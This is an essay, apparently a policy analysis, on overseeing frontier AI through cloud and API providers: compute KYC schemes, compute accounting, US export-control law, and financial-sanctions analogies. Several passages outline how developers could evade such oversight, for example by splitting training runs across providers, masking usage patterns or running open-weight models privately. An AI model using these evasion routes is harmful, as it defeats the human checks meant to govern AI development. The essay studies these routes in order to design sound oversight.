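# Overseeing AI through dependence on cloud and API providers, and how long it can last

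## What cloud and API providers can see, and how payment sanctions work

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models run on thousands of specialised chips at once. Few of their users own such machines, so most depend on suppliers. Some rent chips in a data centre from a compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and run their own software there. Others send requests over the internet to a model running on someone else's computers. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American firms, at well over 60 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure.

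A government can try to oversee users through their suppliers when many users depend on a few suppliers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules already require banks to verify who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious dealings, and some researchers and officials want compute providers to take on similar duties. This works only while customers have no good alternative. Financial sanctions are the closest precedent, because governments also impose them through private companies that the targets find hard to avoid, and some of those targets have since tried to build ways around those companies.

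### What a supplier sees

When a customer rents chips, the provider supplies the machines, power and network, and the customer brings the code and data, whether to train a model (set its internal numbers by running it over a huge body of examples) or to run a finished one (inference). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers learn about their customers, based on privacy policies and interviews with providers. A provider has the customer's name, billing address, card details and the internet addresses used to log in, though a customer can falsify much of this. It also knows which chips the customer ordered and for how many hours, which is very hard to fake because the bill depends on it. Providers track power draw and the traffic between machines to keep the service healthy, and some record how hard each chip is working. They do not ordinarily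 see the code, the training data or the model, because they build their services to prevent it.

Providers can still learn a good deal from chip counts and hours. A customer who rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, for thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds) can use at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, and so cannot have trained a model that needed more using that provider alone. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. Usage patterns also help, because a very large training run keeps its chips at a fairly constant load throughout and exchanges little data with the outside internet. Software trained on such measurements has told ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy in practice, because the researchers mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues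 add that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer can also disguise the pattern by accepting a slower run, or split the work among several providers.

A compute provider can close a customer's account whenever it likes, but it cannot shut down one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running, because it does not know which model is which.

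With an API (application programming interface), the customer instead sends a request, or prompt, to a model on the operator's machines. The prompt has to arrive in a form the model can process, and the answer is produced on the same machines, so the operator can read both, store them, scan them for signs of misuse and refuse a single request without closing the account. Heim and colleagues leave such services out of their study, so this point is inferred from how the connection works. In practice, operators see less than this. An operator may promise business customers not to keep their prompts. If another company has built an app on top of the model, the prompts of thousands of people can arrive under that one company's account. A cloud company may also host a model that another firm developed, in which case the prompts go to the host.

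Some developers instead publish a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, for anyone to download. Once someone downloads such an open-weight model, the developer cannot see who uses it or what prompts they enter, and cannot withdraw it. If a user runs the model on rented chips, the compute provider still sees a bill and a load pattern, but no supplier sees anything if the user runs it on privately owned machines.

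### One dollar payment

Suppose a trading company in Dubai owes a million dollars to a machine maker in Istanbul. Neither the companies nor their banks are American, but the money still goes through the United States. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), who all work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe the steps in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*.

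1. The trading company tells its bank in Dubai to pay. The bank sends a message to the bank in Istanbul with the amount and the names of payer and payee. It uses SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium whose network links more than 11,000 institutions. SWIFT carries messages only. It holds no accounts and moves no money.

2. The Dubai bank keeps its dollars in an account at a bank in the United States, its correspondent bank. It sends the correspondent a message too, with an order to pay, and the correspondent takes a million dollars out of the account.

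3. The correspondent passes the million to another American bank, the one where the Istanbul bank keeps its own dollars. This is dollar clearing, and it happens largely in New York. The two American banks use either Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs and which shifts balances between their accounts at the central bank, or CHIPS, a private system that belongs to large banks and admits only institutions with a regulated American presence.

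4. The second American bank credits the Istanbul bank, and the Istanbul bank credits the machine maker.

The payment from Dubai to Istanbul passes through two American banks, and sanctions take effect there. If the US Treasury has put the machine maker on its list of blocked parties, the first American bank to recognise the name must accept the million dollars and freeze it, so the money neither reaches Istanbul nor goes back to Dubai.

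That depends on the bank having a name to recognise, and for years it often had none. According to the FFIEC manual for US bank examiners, *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, the order to the American correspondent could travel as a plain bank-to-bank message, while the payer and payee appeared only in a separate message between the two foreign banks. In November 2009 SWIFT made a new format compulsory for such payments, with mandatory fields for payer and payee. According to guidance from US bank regulators (FDIC, 2024), SWIFT now rejects a message that leaves either field blank, and American banks should screen all of these messages. Compute providers today are in roughly the same position as those correspondents before 2009. They know who their customers are and how much compute they use, but not what it is for.

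Even now, a correspondent bank's knowledge extends only to the foreign bank it serves. Cipriani and colleagues note that the rules normally require it to examine that bank but not the bank's own customers. Similarly, the operator of an AI model may know the company behind an app but not the person using it.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

The freeze in New York is a primary sanction. It applies to Americans and American companies, and to foreigners when their business involves the United States. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Enforcement Agencies Highlight Non-U.S. Persons’ Obligations to Comply With U.S. Sanctions* (2024), a law firm's advisory, describes the most common case, in which a foreign company routes a forbidden payment through the American financial system and "causes" an American bank to break the law, whether or not the bank knew. British American Tobacco, a British company,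 settled one such case with the Treasury for $508 million.

If the machine maker, already on the list, asks for yuan instead, the payment runs between banks outside the United States, perhaps over CIPS, China's own system for cross-border payments in yuan. No American bank handles it, so nobody in New York can freeze it. A secondary sanction covers this situation by penalising a third party, here the Istanbul bank, for dealing with the target. Mondaq's *New Secondary Sanctions Heighten Risks for Foreign Financial Institutions* explains that such sanctions apply even where a transaction involves no dollars and no Americans.

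The penalty works through the same correspondent accounts. Under the US sanctions rules on Iran, published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), the Treasury either puts strict conditions on a foreign bank's correspondent accounts in the United States or forbids American banks to hold any for it, and then publishes the bank's name. In December 2023 President Biden authorised similar measures against foreign banks that serve Russia's military industry. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base* notes that this power, unlike most of its kind, does not require that the bank knew what it was doing.

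Secondary sanctions extend American power to payments that American banks never handle, but they still rely on foreign banks' need for dollar accounts. The Treasury has to learn of a yuan payment from another source, since no correspondent bank handled it. The threat of losing dollar accounts also works only on a bank that would rather lose the customer, so a small bank with no dollar business worth protecting can ignore it.

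### Watching and excluding

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) built a general theory from cases like these. A bank that wants to send messages to other banks does best to join the system most of them already use, so each new member makes that system more attractive to the next. SWIFT had about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and had become all but unavoidable by 2000. Its founders wanted a cheap and reliable replacement for telex, and nobody planned it as a tool of coercion. Once traffic runs through a hub, though, a government with legal authority over the hub can use it against others, provided its own laws and agencies give it the means. Farrell and Newman call this weaponized interdependence and distinguish two ways a government can do it.

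A state with authority over a network's hub can monitor what passes through it. "Weaponized Interdependence" calls this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can observe everyone else. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on the bank messaging network SWIFT, which kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. For several years, the Treasury secretly used the messages to trace terrorist money.

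A state with authority over a network's hub can also cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In March 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and with its own concerns about Iran's nuclear programme, forbade SWIFT to serve listed Iranian banks, including the central bank, and SWIFT disconnected them. In the nuclear talks that followed, Iran's foreign minister treated lifting the ban as a condition of any deal.

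A government may be able to observe the users of a network without being able to cut them off, or the reverse. On the internet, Farrell and Newman find, the United States collected vast amounts of information from companies on its own soil but mostly did not cut other countries off, partly because it had few legal tools to make technology firms do so and partly because it thought an open internet served it better. With AI, the ability to observe and exclude users depends on how they get access. A compute provider can exclude a customer in minutes but sees little of what the customer does. The operator of a model behind an API can do both. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. Ereli calls computing power "almost a textbook case" of both effects and describes every model trained and every query routed as flowing through a handful of hands. That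 describes API access well enough, but it overstates what a compute provider can observe and leaves out people who run downloaded models on their own machines.

KYC rules work mainly through the panopticon effect. Day to day, providers check identities, keep records and file reports, and they refuse service as a penalty to customers who fail the checks. But cutting off a customer ends the monitoring of that customer, because the provider's records stop at the last login. It also leads other customers to wonder whether they might be next.

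Surveillance alone seems to give users less reason to leave than the threat of exclusion does. While the Treasury's use of SWIFT data stayed secret, it gave them no reason to. When newspapers revealed it in 2006, Europeans objected strongly. Cipriani and colleagues recount that SWIFT then split its processing into two zones, so that American subpoenas could not reach traffic in the European one, which most countries chose. The banks stayed on SWIFT. But after Western politicians called for Russia's removal from SWIFT in 2014, Russia built its own messaging system. Part of the difference may lie in who was complaining rather than what they feared, because European governments had the standing to get SWIFT changed from within and Russia did not.

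Farrell and Newman's own explanation is that states stay locked into a network as long as staying hurts them less than leaving would, and a government that uses its hubs aggressively makes staying worse. Being watched does most users little harm, but being cut off, or having good reason to expect it, can ruin them. The difficulty of leaving matters just as much, and it varies a great deal between markets. A bank that quits SWIFT has to persuade other banks to come along. Farrell and Newman contrast this with oil, which has so many sellers that no single point of control exists and a buyer can go elsewhere. Access to AI has features of both. A few companies own the biggest clusters of chips, but a downloaded model works well even if only one person uses it.

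How long can governments oversee AI through cloud and API providers before the users they most want to watch move to models and machines that those providers cannot see or shut off?

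## The case for overseeing AI through the companies that supply it

On the most hopeful view, this oversight lasts as long as training a leading AI model takes more computing power than a developer can easily find outside a handful of firms. Supporters want a government to see the few users who could build something dangerous, rather than every user, and they think those few will have to place very large orders with suppliers the government can reach.

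Egan and Heim (2023) made the first full proposal of this kind in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a year after the United States restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips could still rent them by the hour, and American cloud firms had no duty to check who was renting.

### A threshold, an identity check and a report

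Egan and Heim would put the new duties on any company that rents out enough chips to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day. They also wanted to leave room to cover firms that own their data centres, since a large technology company could otherwise train a model on its own chips with nobody checking.

The scheme would apply to a customer once the total number of calculations it had bought passed a threshold. The provider can work out that total from the bill. Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold of roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so a company near the threshold could afford to complete the checks, and only a handful of models would have qualified. The provider would get warnings as a customer passed, for example, 50 and 80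 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached it without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either a tiny fraction of the threshold or far more than it.

The government would have to keep adjusting the threshold. The threshold might need to fall as better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations, and it could rise if society got better at coping with what such models do.

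The check resembles the one a bank makes when a company opens an account. The customer supplies proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of its directors and board. For each beneficial owner (anyone who effectively controls the company or holds at least 25 percent of it), the provider also collects a date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It compares all this with official registries. It also asks in general terms what the customer will use the computing for and whether it will sublet any of it. The provider then watches for changes, such as chip activity that looks like training a new model when the customer said it would run a finished one.

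The provider would keep most of this information itself, along with records of the large orders it had filled or refused. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest that the profile could include being on an American sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, having unclear sources of funding, and requesting far more computing than the leading models need. The government could then order the provider to pause or stop the service. Organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies that American firms may not supply freely, would need a licence for any computing above the threshold.

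Egan and Heim are wary of unenforced rules because of what happened in banking. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led banks to file far more reports. It also led some customers to evade reporting by splitting their transactions to stay under the $10,000 limit, a practice called structuring.

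An AI developer could evade oversight by dividing a training run among several accounts or providers. To catch this, Egan and Heim propose that providers compare their customers through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists have in common. American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, so they asked the government for guidance.

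They admit that the scheme leaves a good deal out. In 2023 some fairly small models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and a threshold low enough to catch them would produce more reports than the government could handle. The scheme also covers only training, so it misses anyone who runs a finished model on rented chips. Providers can ask what the chips are for, but often cannot confirm the answer.

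### Four jobs for a provider

In March 2024 the two of them and six co-authors proposed a wider plan. Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with airlines, which governments already require to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and turn some people away. Compute providers would have equivalent duties as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

Security belongs on the list because a stolen model escapes every other kind of oversight. Providers already guard their buildings, keep customers' machines apart and run firewalls. Heim and colleagues judge these measures enough to stop most opportunistic thieves, provided the customer manages its own side, such as staff access and encryption. The measures are almost certainly not enough to stop government hackers, who have as much reason as anyone to want a frontier model.

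Record keeping is the easiest job, since providers already collect most of the data. Under the plan, they would keep it in a form regulators could use and release the details only under a warrant or a specific rule. If an AI system caused harm, investigators could then trace it back to the account that trained it.

Verification takes more work, because the provider has to check what customers say about themselves. Heim and colleagues split it into four tasks. They think providers can probably confirm identities by focusing on the few customers who rent at large scale, though identifying a well-funded customer who wants to hide may require a private intelligence report like those banks commission on risky clients. AI is also making documents easier to forge.

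The next task is workload classification, or telling from usage patterns what kind of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues consider this feasible for very large training runs and for running models at large scale. They suggest that a provider start by listing the few combinations of chips and networking it sells that could train a frontier model. It would run sample jobs on each to learn what training looks like from outside, then ask every customer who rents one to declare what they will use it for. If the measurements did not fit the declaration, the provider would question the customer before reporting them, which partly addresses the worry about false alarms.

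Compute accounting is the most dependable of the four. A determined customer might still train a model partway with one provider, then move it to another and carry on, so that no provider sees a total above the threshold. Heim and colleagues answer that providers should look at the rate of computation as well as the total. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations and a customer rents a cluster that performs 10¹⁹ a second. After forty days the cluster has performed about 3.5 × 10²⁵, well under the threshold. But the provider knows from the first day that a cluster this fast would reach the threshold in under four months, about as long as a large training run can take.

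Providers cannot yet do the last task, checking the details of a job. To confirm that a developer ran a particular safety test, or left a particular dataset out of training, a provider would have to read the customer's code and data. Some recent chips have a sealed area that can produce a signed record of what ran inside it without revealing anything else, and customers might one day use this to prove such claims. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully tested the technique in commercial use.

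Providers can enforce rules by closing a customer's account. They can also take milder steps, such as slowing the customer down, capping the chips it can use, or holding back a large order until it shows that it has notified the government. In 2024, however, no American rule explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might later misuse.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight is harder when the provider and the developer are the same firm or partners, because both gain from fast progress and neither gains from reporting problems. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon, which rented them computing. Oversight through suppliers therefore works best on developers that rent from a company with no stake in them, which is not the case for several of the strongest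 developers. To address this, Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme, limits on such partnerships and direct government inspection.

### Why supporters expect it to last

There are few large suppliers, and most are American. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a big training run. Most of these belong to American technology companies, and only a minority contain specialised AI chips.

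Those chips are also scarce, so a customer who wants thousands of them has to ask well ahead and negotiate with a sales team, which will probably check that the customer can pay. A provider is therefore likely to know about an order big enough to matter before the customer starts using the chips.

Renting out chips also gives a government more control than selling them. Once a chip has been sold abroad, its maker cannot take it back, and the buyer can combine it with others out of sight. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip within the hour. For this reason, Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They thought a ban would make American companies lose business and leave China to concentrate on its own chips or find other suppliers, whereas providers could monitor the customers they kept and cut them off if the danger grew.

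Heim and colleagues doubt that a developer could split the training of a frontier model among enough providers to stay under a government threshold, let alone do so without attracting attention. They assume that each new generation of models needs about ten times the computing of the last. If the government sets the threshold just above the largest existing models, a developer who wants to train the next generation unnoticed has to split the job into more than ten parts and find more than ten providers, each with a suitable cluster to spare.

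This argument depends on the factor of ten. If cleverer training lets a developer build a dangerous model at a size just over the threshold, splitting the work between two providers is enough to stay under it. The government could lower the threshold in response, as Egan and Heim foresaw, but each cut would bring in more ordinary customers, and the scheme's main attraction was that it affected so few.

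Some members of Congress base the case for durability on control of chipmaking. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), a report on the Chinese Communist Party's pursuit of advanced AI, that the United States and its allies still control the decisive chokepoints. Its best example is the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest features on chips. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept these machines out of China since 2019, and the committee reports that China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale.

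China is further behind in the special memory that feeds data to AI processors. The committee cites an estimate that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much of it as China in 2025. The projection for 2026 is 70 times as much. The ratio is bound to fall quickly because China is starting from almost nothing, and 70 times is still an enormous lead. But the size of the gap in one year is a poor guide to how long it will last. The committee concludes that China could not field a competitive AI industry without Western supplies, but this describes the present. It also quotes a Chinese industry official who says the purpose of importing chips is to catch up.

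The committee also recommends prohibiting Chinese entities from renting controlled chips anywhere, and would treat remote access to controlled computing or model capability much like an export. By contrast, Egan and Heim had treated dependence as a reason to keep such customers and monitor them.

A third argument is for controls at several points instead of one. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers get around the controls and developers get more out of weaker hardware. It proposes combining limits on the computing available for training, the queries people may put to a finished model, and who can be a cloud customer. An adversary would find it much harder to get around all three than one or two.

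That holds if each layer takes a separate effort to defeat, but often it would not. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on privately owned machines escapes both the query limits and the identity check in one step, leaving only the limit on training. Chatham House also warns, as most supporters do not, that the controls work only while Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. It advises other countries to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control.

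### What American law has done with the idea

The US government took up customer checks for computing before Egan and Heim did, in response to foreign hackers who were renting American servers to launch attacks. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules for infrastructure as a service, the legal term that covers most rented computing. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the order as a response to malicious cyber actors, and it did not concern AI.

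President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report any foreign customer who used their services to train a very large model, with an initial threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. In 2024, a developer would have needed to run tens of thousands of the best chips for about three months to reach that threshold.

On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed a single rule that would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and find out whether foreigners were using American data centres to train AI models, according to a law firm's summary, Akin's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). Egan and Heim had imagined light checks for everyone and thorough ones for a few very large customers, but the proposal was more burdensome. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your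 Customer & Other Requirements* lists internal and outside audits, government approval of each provider's identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties. The proposal also covered companies that only speed up web pages or translate domain names.

The duty to report AI training was vague as well. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that a provider would have had to report any transaction that it knew, or had strong reason to suspect, "could result" in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. A model that writes good software can help to write an attack, so a cautious provider might have reported nearly every large training run by a foreigner. i2Coalition, a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be able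 to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. This would have spared providers a difficult judgement but left the government relying on the claims of the customers it wanted to monitor.

The proposal then stalled. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the basis for the reports on AI training, though the identity checks rested on Trump's own 2021 order. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. In April 2026 the House committee still called restrictions on accessing advanced chips through the cloud "non-existent".

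The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let BIS control remote use of chips as it already controls their shipment. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), BIS had no clear authority to require licences for cloud services because it did not regard them as exports. Before imposing controls under the House text, the government would have to find that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

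The Senate has been slower. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced their own version in December 2025, and the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that supports the idea, objects in its *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. The bill was still moving through Congress when the law firm Freshfields reviewed it on 30 July 2026 in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* It lapses if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Commerce has since acted under its existing powers. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing to Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

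Lawmakers still want providers to watch their customers, but they now ask for less. In June 2026 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee, and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a Cloud Security Act. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Two years earlier, the department had proposed requiring such reports.

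### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Many cloud customers pay for a promise that the provider will not look at their work. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only what the provider already knows from the order and the bill. Heim and colleagues add that these customers are large companies, whose business data has less legal protection than a private person's data. These arguments mostly hold for information about computing use, but they are weaker for the identity file, which contains the home addresses and birth dates of the company's owners.

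Foreign customers also have reason to worry about who might receive a report on them. European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the American government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to hand over access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that a provider could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some information with Washington. They also recommend sealed computing, so that a provider has no sensitive data to surrender even under orders. But sealed computing would also hide that data from the provider, which is supposed to be checking for misuse.

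Banking is a discouraging precedent on cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime. They expect a far smaller bill for computing, because a few rich providers would be checking a few rich customers. That answers the cost objection to their own scheme, but not to a rule like the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues distanced themselves from that part of the proposal. They also warn that compliance costs could keep small providers out of the market and increase the largest providers' share. Microsoft was among the first companies to call for customer checks.

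Egan and Heim take the danger of driving customers away more seriously than the others. They write that if the United States acts alone, it may make its providers less attractive and push customers who value privacy towards countries with looser rules, which over time could weaken the American lead on which the scheme depends. They want other countries to adopt the same checks, starting with diplomacy and a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short. They would back the diplomacy with a threat to withhold advanced chips from countries that refuse.

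Heim and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this approach. Nearly every government wants to stop terrorist financing, but some may welcome AI companies escaping supervision elsewhere, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. India, Japan and Britain were already looking at building more computing capacity of their own, which could make them less interested in common rules. And the threat to withhold chips works only while the United States and its partners make the best ones. Heim and colleagues leave the question of how many customers would move, and how quickly, to further research.

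## The case that pressure drives users to build alternatives

Egan and Heim's fear that strict checks would push customers abroad resembles an earlier concern about financial sanctions. Lew (2016), in *U.S. Treasury Secretary Jacob J. Lew on the Evolution of Sanctions*, warned while he was in charge of American sanctions that if they made business too complicated or unpredictable, transactions might begin to leave the United States altogether, and later sanctions would then have less effect. He was particularly worried about secondary sanctions. He did not want the extreme measures that Washington had used on Iran, after eight years of building support abroad, to become the starting point in every new crisis. He also recalled the embargo on Cuba, which the United States kept up alone for five decades. Canada and the European Union responded with laws that forbade their own companies to comply.

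Building an alternative is like buying insurance. Suppose a trading firm would lose $100 million if American banks cut it off from dollars. It could avoid the loss with a separate payment route that costs $30 million to build and $2 million a year to run. If the firm puts the chance of a cut-off at 1 percent a year, its expected loss is $1 million a year, which is less than the route's running cost, so the route is not worth building. If the US government then cuts off several similar firms and the estimate rises to 10 percent, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the route pays for itself in about four years.

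By the same arithmetic, firms might keep the route even after the pressure eases. If the risk falls back to 3 percent, hardly anyone would spend $30 million to avoid an expected loss of $3 million a year. But a firm that already has the route will keep paying $2 million a year to run it, because that is less than the expected loss.

### Evasion, adaptation and decoupling

In *The Decoupling Dilemma*, an essay in the journal *International Organization*, Tan (2025) turns this reasoning into a theory of how sanctions erode the system they rely on. Tan sorts the ways sanctioned firms and governments respond by how much they invest in getting around the sanctions.

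- Evasion is concealment to get one transaction through. The blocked machine maker in Istanbul might send its bill from a shell company with a clean name.
- Adaptation is a workaround that has become routine. The machine maker might sell everything through the same middleman in a third country, who still receives dollars.
- Decoupling, which Tan calls "governance decoupling", means building different rules, venues and payment channels. Buyer and seller might invoice in yuan, settle through CIPS and take their disputes to a court outside the United States.

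Under evasion and adaptation, dollars still pass through New York, so an American bank that identifies the shell company or the middleman can freeze the next payment. Better screening, like the message format that SWIFT made compulsory in 2009, can restore lost oversight. Decoupling removes the American bank from the payment, so better screening can't help. In AI, evasion would be giving a cloud provider false papers, adaptation would be renting American-owned chips month after month through a foreign subsidiary, and decoupling would be running an open-weight model on privately owned machines.

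Tan thinks decoupling is likely only under three conditions. First, the target needs a credible outside option, another system that works well enough to use. It doesn't have to exist at the start, because repeated pressure creates demand, which can eventually produce a supplier. Second, switching costs have to be low enough, and they vary across the system. Changing how two countries settle their trade is far easier than replacing the dollar in central bank reserves, so Tan expects messaging and settlement to move first. Third, the workarounds have to become institutions. Once governments and firms have paid for a second route, rules and further infrastructure develop around it, and going back becomes expensive too.

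Tan counts a change as decoupling only if it outlasts the sanctions that prompted it and spreads to countries not under sanction. Signs include disputes moving to courts outside the United States, and membership of financial messaging systems other than SWIFT continuing to grow after sanctions ease. Iran's response to the American financial sanctions of 2010 did not meet the first condition. It turned to barter, middlemen and trade in other currencies, but when the nuclear deal took effect in 2016, its banks reconnected to SWIFT and stayed until the restrictions returned.

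It is hard to tell whether a change will outlast sanctions that are still in place. Russia has been under some Western sanctions since 2014 and far heavier ones since 2022, so we cannot yet know whether its banks would return to dollars if they could. The spread of alternatives to other countries is easier to observe, but it is weaker evidence of what caused the change. A bank in a country that Washington has never threatened may have joined CIPS simply because its customers buy from China. Tan predicts that the dollar will gradually lose ground at the margins rather than fall from its central position, which has barely changed.

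Even a gradual loss would reduce what the United States can see. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Subduing the Enemy Without Fighting* argues that power over a network depends on how much traffic runs through its centre. Each payment that moves to a bilateral or parallel channel is one fewer that the hub can monitor. A government that cuts users off too often (the chokepoint effect) can therefore lose its ability to monitor them (the panopticon effect).

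### Carrying the argument over to AI

In *Sovereignty by Download*, a 2026 essay for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Rohozinski compares open-weight models to stablecoins because people can use either without a Western gatekeeper. Stablecoins are digital tokens that let people pay each other without a bank, and their issuers promise a fixed value, usually one dollar. Rohozinski argues that each tightening of chip controls strengthens the case for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, just as each new country on a sanctions list strengthens the case for stablecoins.

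A Chinese model does not have to be the best to serve as an alternative. In April 2026 Kimi K2.6, a free model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led a ranking of open-weight models. Rohozinski thinks smaller, "good enough" systems may outlast more capable ones whose terms an American president can change.

The comparison with stablecoins is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. Rohozinski himself also attributes their spread to the many people banks never served and to wallets that run on a $40 phone, neither of which has much to do with sanctions. Stablecoins are also easier to control than downloaded models, because the company that issues a token can usually freeze it, while a developer cannot disable a copy of a model on someone else's machine. So if pressure does push AI users to downloaded models, they could be harder to control than people who leave banks for stablecoins.

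In *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, Sun (2026) describes a four-step loop through which this process might work inside China. The loop begins when American controls reduce the supply of advanced foreign chips. Chinese firms then depend more on domestic computing, which local governments subsidise. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, for example, refunds 40 percent of a firm's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it does not, so a firm that spends 20 million yuan gets back 8 million instead of 6 million.

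That dependence gives firms a reason to follow the government's priorities without being ordered to. Many of them also sell to state customers, and none may offer generative AI to the Chinese public without registering first. To reach the performance that earns further support, they seek capability from any source they can, including through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, often an American one. When the US government notices, it tightens the controls, and the cycle repeats.

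Sun argues that the loop works only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models, since a firm that cannot reach the benchmarks gains nothing from the subsidy. Sun judges that the controls have not put Chinese chips that far behind, and cites Lennart Heim, who co-authored the original proposal for customer checks. Heim has acknowledged that China can still develop individual competitive models, because training one takes only a fraction of a country's total computing power.

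This account explains well why Chinese firms would want to use Chinese chips. It does not show that China ends up with better AI than it would have had with free access to American hardware, and Sun accepts that the controls have raised Chinese costs, slowed some transfers and preserved part of the American lead. The controls can give firms more reason to build alternatives while making it harder to do so. That added motive still matters for oversight, because American cloud providers cannot monitor a Chinese developer that trains on domestic chips, even if its model is weaker.

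### Wanting to leave and being able to

Few countries could end their dependence on foreign AI suppliers completely. Brookings (2026) finds chokepoints at every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to talent, and recommends that countries manage their dependence through alliances and a wider choice of suppliers. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, most governments that talk of AI sovereignty want assured access to foreign models and chips, plus some capacity at home in case that access fails, and do not expect to make everything themselves. Tan reports similar difficulties under sanctions, including economic strain in Iran, slower innovation in Russia and a collapse in output in Venezuela. Tan grants that workarounds often perform badly, but argues that they last where pressure is repeated and a large partner, above all China, is willing to help.

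Relying on that partner carries its own risks. According to another article on Lawfare, Ethiopia built its telephone network with a Chinese supplier and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining power, and China's open-weight models pose a similar risk. Chinese firms face a harsher version of this risk. Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, moved its headquarters to Singapore and took American investment. When Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion, Beijing barred its co-founders from leaving the country and in April 2026 ordered the parties to withdraw the deal.

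Users can escape oversight by cloud and API providers without becoming fully independent. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, perhaps with American chips inside them, still depends on foreign suppliers for its next model and chips, but no American company can read its prompts or shut the model off.

A more serious problem for the backlash argument is that users may be leaving for reasons unrelated to pressure. Tan concedes that China's rise and erratic American policy would weigh on the dollar even without sanctions. Sun concedes that China has used subsidies, entry permits and barriers to exit since the early 2000s, in solar panels and electric cars as well as semiconductors.

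Another cause, according to Weymouth (2025) in *Digital Disintegration*, is governments' reaction to the power of private companies such as Nvidia, which supplies 92 percent of the specialised processors in data centres, and OpenAI, which sets the terms on which others may use its best models. A government worried about that power would want its own AI even if Washington had never imposed a sanction.

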